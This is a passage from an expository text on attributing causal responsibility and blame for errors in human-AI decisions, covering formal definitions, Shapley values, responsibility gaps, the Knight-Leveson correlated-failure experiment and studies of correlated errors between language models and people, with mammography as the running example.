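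In the case of the radiologist who deferred to the AI but was also too tired to see the mass, the deference corresponds to Suzy's rock and the tiredness to Billy's, so the deference is the cause. The definition gives this result only if the model includes a variable for whether the radiologist's own reading decided the verdict. Chockler and Halpern show that Billy also counts as a cause in a cruder model of the bottle example, which has no variables for which rock hit the bottle. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better. The dependence also means that a premise missing from the model can never be identified as a cause, just as it can't be if it is missing from a list of components.

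Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Under the stricter recall rule, the two "clear" verdicts together are then the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Something either is an actual cause or it isn't. To allow for degrees, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

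$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before a single vote mattered, so each supporter has 1/6. The degrees do not have to add up to 1. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, this measure matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

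Their *degree of blame* also takes into account what the party believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations *s* that the party considered possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\times \text{responsibility in } s.$$

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

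The degree of blame can be calculated from beliefs other than those the party actually held. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high given the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula does not specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, so their "blame" is narrower than a judgment that someone should have acted otherwise.

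### The missed cancer under two rules

If a recall needs only one flag, either reader could have changed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each "clear" has responsibility 1. If it needs both flags, the other verdict would also have to change, so *k* = 1 and each "clear" has responsibility 1/2. In general, if a recall needs *m* flags and nobody flags, each "clear" has responsibility 1/*m*, however many readers there are.

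If the readers were instead shown a healthy scan from another patient by mistake, both verdicts are still causes, with the same degrees of responsibility as before, even though neither reader made an error. The mix-up is also a cause, and its degree of responsibility is 1 under either rule if both readers would have flagged the patient's own scan.

| Recall rule | AI's "clear" | Radiologist's "clear" | Mix-up |
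|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both must flag | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The shared assumption scores higher than the two verdicts under the stricter rule, because correcting it changes both verdicts. The scores under the other rule don't distinguish a false premise from two correct readings.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds information about what normally happens, to repair cases where the definition clashes with intuition. Radiologists normally call a healthy image "clear", so the investigator can disregard a world in which a radiologist flags it. A world with the right scan is more normal than the real one, so the mix-up remains as the only cause. Most people would want this answer, but the investigator reached it by supplying a standard for how each part should behave, which a judgment of fault also needs.

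When one flag is enough, the radiologist's degree of blame for the mix-up is the chance, before the verdict, that the scan was wrong and the woman had cancer. We assume, as before, that 1% of scans belong to the wrong patient and that a wrong scan always reads "clear". In the German study, screening found cancer in 0.75% of the women, so the degree of blame is 0.01 × 0.0075, or about 1 in 13,000. If the name on the screen was visibly wrong, the radiologist should have been sure of the mix-up, and the degree of blame is a hundred times higher, at 0.75%. Even that figure is low because most women who come for screening don't have cancer, so comparing the two figures is more useful than looking at either alone.

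After the diagnosis, everyone knows that she had cancer and that one flag would have led to her recall. Given that knowledge, the radiologist's degree of blame is 1, whatever went wrong. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of the three standards: what the person believed before acting, what they should have believed, and what they believed afterwards.

### Shapley values

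Another way to assign responsibility is to divide a fixed total among the parties. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, gives party *i* the share

$$\sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *n* is the number of parties and *v*(*S*) is how much the outcome would improve if the group *S* had acted correctly. In effect, the investigator corrects the parties one at a time in a random order and credits each improvement to the party whose correction produced it. For the missed cancer, each reader gets 1/2 under both rules, so the Shapley value does not register the difference that the degree of responsibility does.

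The Shapley value can differ between parties that have the same degree of responsibility. Suppose that a clinic recalls a woman only if the AI and at least one of two radiologists flag her scan, and all three call it "clear". Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the AI belongs to both of the pairs whose flags would have led to a recall, so its Shapley value is 2/3, against 1/6 for each radiologist. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, criticise the degree of responsibility for ignoring such differences. They also note that investigators can compare it across causal models, whereas a Shapley-based share only compares parties within one.

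### A framework for people working with AI

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) models a common arrangement in which the AI handles the easy cases. The AI produces an answer and a level of confidence for each case. If its confidence is high, its answer becomes the final decision. If its confidence is low, it flags the case for a person, who decides after seeing both the case and the AI's answer.

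They measure how blameworthy an action *a* is by comparing it with an alternative *a*′. In their applications, *a* is adopting such an arrangement and *a*′ is leaving every case to people:

$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\; P(\text{error}\mid a) - P(\text{error}\mid a')\}.$$

Because the arrangement may also save money or time, Qi and colleagues multiply δ by a discount γ between 0 and 1 that depends on the expected cost of each option. If people err in 10% of cases and the arrangement errs in 14%, δ is 0.04, and a discount of 1/2 would reduce it to 0.02. They do not specify how to calculate γ from these costs, and they apply no discount in either of their examples. The result measures the decision to adopt the arrangement and does not divide responsibility between the person and the AI.

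Qi and colleagues call a particular error *inevitable* if a person working alone would also have made it, and *avoidable* otherwise. They set a strict standard for what the AI should have foreseen, because they assume it should always consider that a person might do better. The AI and whoever designed its flagging rule are therefore responsible for an unflagged error even if asking for help would have changed nothing. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive.

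Qi and colleagues first apply their definition to essay grading. Two assessors had each scored essays by 13- and 14-year-olds on a scale of 1 to 6, and the final grade was the sum of the two scores, with an expert settling large disagreements. Qi and colleagues replaced one assessor with GPT-4. The new grades agreed with the originals at 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. Their definition requires a difference between two probabilities of error, but this number is one minus an agreement score. The alternative of keeping the human assessor also can't produce errors, because the human assessors' grades define the right answer, so any case where GPT-4 was right and the assessors were wrong would count against GPT-4.

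The second application uses 5,863 chest X-rays that show either pneumonia or healthy lungs. A small neural network plays the AI, and a stronger one plays the doctor. Compared with the "doctor" alone, the arrangement lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. It made 158 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, AI asked for help | 2 | The person |
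| Inevitable, AI did not ask | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |

The AI and the designer are thus responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, or 99%. But only the 73 avoidable errors, or 46% of the total, depended on the AI's failure to ask for help. Its silence on the other 83 made no difference and may not have been a fault, since an AI that asked whenever it could be wrong would ask about everything. The cost discount could express this trade-off between preventing errors and asking too often, but it applies only to the overall measure.

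The definitions also assign responsibility for over-reliance to the wrong parties. Suppose the AI asks for help, and a doctor who would have been right alone sees its wrong answer and follows it. The error counts as avoidable, so the AI and the designer are held responsible, even though the AI asked for help and the doctor made the decision. The experiment could not reveal this problem because it used a second neural network in place of the human, and that network doesn't defer to anyone. According to the paper's conclusion, avoidable errors are divided by whether the AI asked for help. That would solve the problem, but the paper's definitions and counts don't divide them that way.

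A scan labelled with the wrong patient's name causes a similar problem. A doctor alone would also have called the healthy image "clear", and the AI had no reason to be unsure, so the error counts as inevitable and unflagged. The framework then assigns responsibility to the AI and the designer, although the AI read the image correctly, and leaves out whoever mislabelled the scan.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their framework to Shapley values and actual causation. One is that the older methods put more blame on agents who contribute more to a task. This is true if contributing more means having more influence on the outcome, but not if it means doing more work. In the clinic that needs the AI's flag and at least one radiologist's, the AI gets 2/3 of the blame because its flag is always required, although it read the scan no worse than the others. But if correcting an agent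 would never improve the outcome, its Shapley value for the failure is zero, however many cases it handled.

Their other reason is that the older methods rely on real-world probabilities, when AI systems should be judged by what they ought to have known. That is a fair criticism of the degree of responsibility, which ignores beliefs. But Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can already use what a party should have known, as in the example of the doctor and the drug.

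### Decisions in sequence

Many human-AI decisions take several steps, and each party reacts to what the other has done. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study how to divide blame for a team's shortfall, the gap between its average performance and the best it could have achieved. They show that the Shapley value can penalise a party for doing better.

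An invented example shows how this happens. A clinician supervises an AI that often recommends poor treatments. 50% of patients recover if the clinician trusts the AI, and 60% recover if the clinician often overrides it. If the AI were perfect, 100% would recover with a clinician who trusted it, but only 70% with one who often overrode it. The table gives the blame in percentage points.

| | Clinician trusts the AI | Clinician often overrides it |
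|---|---|---|
| Shortfall to explain | 50 | 40 |
| Shapley value: clinician, AI | 5, 45 | 15, 25 |
| Marginal contribution: clinician, AI | 10, 50 | 0, 10 |
| Average participation: clinician, AI | 12, 25 | 7, 10 |

Overriding the AI helps patients, yet it triples the clinician's Shapley value, because a clinician who often overrides would also limit the gains from a perfect AI. *Marginal contribution* is the improvement that one party could make alone. It assigns the clinician less blame for overriding, but the blame in the first column adds up to 60 points for a shortfall of 50. *Average participation*, which Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, splits each group's possible improvement among the members who contribute to it and averages over the groups. It also assigns the clinician less blame for overriding here, and the total never exceeds the shortfall, but it leaves much of the shortfall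 unassigned.

They prove that no method can simultaneously account for exactly the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to parties who make no difference, and never raise a party's blame for improving the result. They also require that an investigator's uncertainty about how the parties behave never increase anyone's blame. Each party therefore gets the lowest figure consistent with the evidence, which reduces the total blame further.

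Actual causation is also difficult to determine when one agent reacts to another. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who has seen this poisons the wine. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined world as in the real one.

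The researchers compared the definitions on a card game for two teams of two players. In at least half of the games where one team took 12 actions in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two of those actions among the causes. Correcting such mistakes changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The researchers had complete knowledge of the simple rules the players followed, which investigators of real cases can't expect.

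The formula 1/(*k* + 1) is also open to manipulation. An assassin who poisons the water once has responsibility 1, but one who would have tried again if the first attempt had not happened has 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. Similarly, an AI that would have repeated its bad advice gets a lower score than one that would have given it only once. The 2022 paper fixes this by not counting an agent's own later actions among the extra changes.

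An investigator can separate a bad recommendation from a bad response to it by tracing how an action affected the outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) points out that a different recommendation might have saved a patient only because the clinician would have reacted differently, not because the treatment was better. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. The paper attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

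These percentages depend on an assumption about how random factors enter the model. Two models can fit the same records perfectly and still give different answers about what would have happened to this patient, so Triantafyllou and colleagues restrict how those factors may enter. Because they use a simulator, they also know how the patient and both decision-makers behave, which a hospital would have to estimate.

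### Outcomes that no single party could have prevented

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) sets a stricter test for responsibility than being one of several causes. A party is responsible only if at some point it could have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did. There is a *responsibility gap* if no party meets this test, and *diffusion* of responsibility if several do. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) treats diffusion as undesirable too, because each party can blame the others.

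When the two readers work independently, the recall rule determines who is responsible for each kind of mistake:

| Recall rule | Missed cancer | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | Both readers | Nobody |
| Both must flag | Nobody | Both readers |

Under the stricter rule, each "clear" had a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the missed cancer. On this test, however, neither reader is responsible, because neither could be sure the other would flag it. Switching rules only moves this gap in responsibility from one kind of mistake to the other.

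Having the parties act in turn sometimes ensures that someone is responsible for a failure. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that must send a man and a woman in matching costumes. If the two men and one woman choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. But in many US states, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor could still have refused, so nobody is responsible for the execution. A clinic that requires flags from both the AI and the radiologist has the same problem. If the AI reads the scan first and flags it, a radiologist who then calls it "clear" is responsible, but if the AI's reading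 is "clear", nobody is.

Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see what has happened so far, responsibility gaps disappear exactly when every possible course of the decision includes a point at which one party alone can secure either outcome. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. A dean who may either decide a matter or pass it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides. If a vice president only breaks ties and the two voters agree, none of the three is responsible. Two readers with an arbiter for disagreements have the same structure, so two "clear" verdicts leave a gap. The three readers in the German study also leave a gap, because a flag there led only to a meeting that might have dismissed it. Giving the radiologist the final word, whatever the AI's verdict, removes the gap.

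This solution weakens when the person with the final word lacks information. Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws. Bob could have picked the long straw, but he didn't know which one it was, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for picking the short one. They therefore hold a party responsible only if it also knew how to secure the other outcome. With a mixed-up scan, responsibility then depends on how the investigator defines the outcome. A radiologist with the final word knows that recalling every woman would prevent every missed cancer, and so is responsible for a missed cancer. But if the outcome is any wrong decision, whether a missed cancer or an unnecessary recall, the radiologist had no way of knowing which choice would avoid it, so the responsibility gap returns.

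With two readers, anyone can check for gaps by writing out a table. For larger systems that act in a fixed order, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps or diffusion is so hard that they expect no efficient general procedure.

A clinic could also remove the gap by letting the AI decide alone, because the AI would then always meet the test. But this would create a "responsibility gap" in another sense that Naumov and Tao note researchers also use, where the decision-maker is not a moral agent. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility should probably pass to the AI's owners and manufacturers.

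## The Knight and Leveson experiment on shared mistakes

The 50% estimate for the missed cancer assumed that the AI and the radiologist miss cancers independently of each other. Some engineers made the same assumption about computer programs. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input, so the vote should be far more reliable than any one program. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and rejected it. The same kind of test works for a person and a model, but it doesn't show why the two fail together.

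### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

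The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

To find out how often the programs should have failed together, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate, *p*ᵢ, and calculated the chance that more than one would fail on the same input if failures were independent:

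$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic, with *K* = 1,255 and *n* = 1,000,000, was

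$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} = 100.51,$$

when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot about 180°. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first one failed too.

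Programmers who make the same mistake don't necessarily produce programs that fail together. The four programs that compared cosines shared a false premise, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different mistakes caused correlated failures, because some inputs were difficult in several parts of the problem. When several components fail for one underlying reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Here the reason could be a shared misconception or just a hard input.

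The researchers installed each correction so that they could switch it on separately, which let them run a counterfactual test on each fault.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In one, the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the relevant question was whether programs fail on the same inputs, because a vote compares outputs, and that the UCLA team had not tested this statistically. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test it, on 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected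 the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Avizienis also attributed the result to a "casual programming process", and others said 200 acceptance tests were too few. But the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment (whose test inputs may have been unusually difficult). Knight and Leveson also replied that the students had already tested their programs themselves, and that in another study even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Critics also objected that the programmers were students rather than professionals and that the programs were only a few hundred lines long, but the UCLA experiments had the same limits. One of Knight and Leveson's participants, who had more than ten years' professional experience, also wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program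 by a student who had none.

These replies are convincing on the narrow point that the programs did not fail independently, which is all Knight and Leveson claimed, and only for this one problem. Their figures show that voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would still have improved the system by using a vote, but would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

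### Correlated error in a person and a model

For two parties, A and B, the usual measure is the correlation between their errors,

$$\rho = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}},$$

where *p*_A and *p*_B are their error rates and *p*_AB is how often both are wrong. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases. Suppose that a person and a model each err on 10% of cases. Independence predicts that both will be wrong on 1%. If an investigator finds that both are wrong on 5%, the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.44.

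This changes the probable explanation of the missed cancer. As before, assume that 1% of scans belong to another patient and always read "clear". If the AI and the radiologist both miss 5% of cancers on correctly labelled scans, then

$$P(\text{wrong scan}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.01}{0.0595} \approx 17\%.$$

The probability falls from about 50% because a double miss is now five times as common, while mix-ups are as rare as before. But the investigator has to know where the 5% came from. If it came from clinic records in which nobody had noticed the mix-ups, the 5% already includes them, and the probability is 0.01/0.05, or 20%.

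The real correlation may be higher. In the French double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the first reader, an AI or a radiologist, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32. When the first reader had found the cancer, the second missed it in 13 of 316 readings. These counts give a correlation of about 0.61. But the second readers could see the first readers' marks, so they may have missed some cancers because nobody had marked them and others because the cancers were hard to see.

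### What the correlation cannot show

People and models can err together because one copies the other, because some cases are hard for both, or because both rely on a false premise. The table gives an invented example of each. In all three, each party errs on 10% of cases and both err on 5%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.44. The last three columns show what an investigator would find after changing one thing.

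| Explanation | How it produces 5% | Joint error if both judge separately | Correlation among equally hard cases | Joint error with the premise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The person adopts the model's answer in 44% of cases | 1% | 0.44 | 5% |
| Hard cases | Each gets half of the hardest fifth wrong, and nothing else | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Shared premise | A premise is false in 4.7% of cases; in the rest, each errs on 5.6% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.3% |

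To test for copying, the investigator needs judgments that each party made before seeing the other's. Any correlation between these judgments comes from something other than copying.

To test for hard cases, the investigator compares the two parties only on cases of similar difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had worked out the theory for programs, using a function that describes how prone programmers are to faults that make programs fail together. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. Two programs that people write separately then fail together with probability

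$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal only the first term, the square of the average. But when some inputs are harder than others, the variance is above zero, so even programmers who have nothing in common will produce correlated failures. In the table's example of hard cases, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, or 5%.

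Matching on difficulty can also hide a shared premise. An investigator might measure a scan's difficulty by how many other radiologists miss the cancer. But if those radiologists are all looking at the wrong patient's scan, they will all call it "clear", and the case will look extremely hard. The measure of difficulty has to come from people who don't rely on the suspected premise.

An investigator can test for a shared premise by correcting it and leaving everything else unchanged. For the missed cancer, this means showing both readers the woman's own scan. If a model's instructions contained a false statement, the investigator can correct it and run the model again. This is the most direct of the tests, but someone has to suspect the premise first.

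### Models that err together

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with it again. People also ask several models the same question and trust the majority answer. Both methods assume that separate versions or models will rarely make the same mistake.

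In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that got a question wrong. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned the same falsehood, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

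Developers also use panels of models to judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

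$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were all wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

To check whether hard items were responsible, Kohli then sorted the items by how much the 100 people disagreed and simulated independent judges at each level of disagreement. The panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of this gap. Difficulty may explain more than this, because the items that divide people are not necessarily the ones that models often get wrong.

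*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors were more strongly correlated among better AI judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.47 after adjusting for difficulty. However, difficulty was measured using weaker models, which may struggle with different things.

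The weaker models' errors were nearly independent of the leading models' errors (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five weaker judges to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves, so an independent second opinion can still be too inaccurate to help.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. A model's repeated answers to each question scattered independently around an average that was itself wrong. Asking the same model more times averages out the scatter but leaves the error in the average. Other models often made the same error, with correlations of about 0.65 between models on measures that limit the effect of extreme values.

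### Models that err with people

The evidence on people and models is thinner and more mixed. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well 136 people and four models could spot AI-generated images of the kind submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. Of the 1,400 images, 1,200 were AI-generated. The models' results correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84) but only weakly with people's (0.26 to 0.34). Neither group saw the other's answers, so copying can't explain the correlation between people and models. Hard cases probably explain some of it, because both groups caught more than 90% of one image generator's fakes and fewer than half of another's.

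People and models were both wrong on 15.2% of images, so a second look by either would not have helped. On others, one was right where the other was wrong. All four models classified a fake image of burnt toast on a plate next to fresh tomatoes as real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

In other tasks, people and models make much more similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that on everyday reasoning problems, language models' answers often match individual people's about as well as people's answers match each other's. In mammography, van Winkel and colleagues found that an AI and radiologists missed different kinds of cancer. But they selected only cases on which the two disagreed. This excluded every cancer that both missed, so their result can't show how often the two fail together.

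Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, investigated whether people had copied models. Three models forecast 568 events that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because two forecasters who both give a 50% chance will be off by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens, even if 50% was the best possible forecast.

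To test for copying, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models', but only about as much as expected given that they also moved towards the truth. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people did not copy. The pattern of people's errors across five topics already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, so copying from ChatGPT can't explain that resemblance. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, although five topics are too few to be sure.

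### False consensus in medical teams of models

Copying is easier to observe when the parties talk to each other and leave a record. Some medical AI systems imitate a hospital team, with several copies of a language model playing specialists who discuss a case and agree on an answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six such designs. They read records of the discussions and listed ten recurring kinds of failure, then used another model to check 14,400 cases for them.

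In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 17%, an agent stated something that the case file or image did not support, and such claims often survived into later rounds. One agent mistook a label in a pathology photograph for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation, and the later discussion built on this error. In 29% of cases, the team gave an answer extra weight because of the role of the agent that gave it. This rose from 35% of checks the first time a team combined its views to 69% by the third. In 5% of cases, an incorrect consensus overrode a minority that had been right.

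These percentages are rough, since medical experts disagreed with 48 of the 200 failures they checked from those the auditing model had flagged. Still, the records show why agreement among several agents at the end of a discussion doesn't amount to several pieces of evidence. An investigator should count the answers the agents gave before seeing each other's, though even those may be correlated, because the same model often plays every specialist.

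### Wrong reference labels

All of these calculations require someone to know the right answer. If the answer key is wrong, a person and a model who are both right will appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose that each errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently, and that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. On the questions with a wrong key, both look wrong whenever both are right, which is 81% of the time. The apparent rate of joint error is

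$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.81 = 0.05,$$

five times the true rate, and the apparent correlation is 0.25 instead of 0.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of the labels for their ten weaker judges. The correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But these judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs anyway, and wrong labels matter more when judges are accurate. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges who each truly erred on 3.3% of pairs, independently, would appear to be 92% accurate with a correlation of about 0.56. Those are almost exactly the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok. Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole correlation, because they would also have produced a correlation of about 0.12 between the errors of the leading judges and those of the weaker ones, and the researchers found 0.07. For the rough estimates of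 quantities, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

Knight and Leveson faced the same problem with their gold program. If it had been wrong on an input that most of the 27 student programs got right, those programs would all have appeared to fail together. No more than eight ever did, so the gold program made no error of this kind.

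A reference can also hide joint errors. Some engineers tested pairs of programs by assuming the output was right whenever the two agreed, and Knight and Leveson point out that such a test can't detect a fault common to both. The German screening study had the same limitation, because it counted a woman as negative if no reader flagged her. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that the measured error rates of mammography programs depended partly on how complete each study's reference was.

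The reference can even be another model. Kim and colleagues graded models by whether their answers matched those of a "judge" model. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as errors when its own answers were wrong. An investigator who used such a judge to decide whether a person or a model was at fault could blame whichever was right.

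## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI

An experimenter can tell whether an error came from the advice or from how the person used it by recording the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision in each case. Economists have done this with professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average.

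### Over-reliance and under-reliance in a yes-or-no task

Suppose that a person working alone is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, and that their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. Suppose also that the person is still wrong in 15% of cases after seeing the AI's advice, and never overrules an answer that both gave. Then in 13% of all cases, either the person's first judgment or the AI's advice was right, and the person went with the other. The table shows one way to arrive at 15%.

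| First judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Name | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | – | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 4% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 9% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | 2% |

Two rows have no name because nobody can infer reliance when the first judgment and the AI's advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers use different names for the other rows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that some use "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

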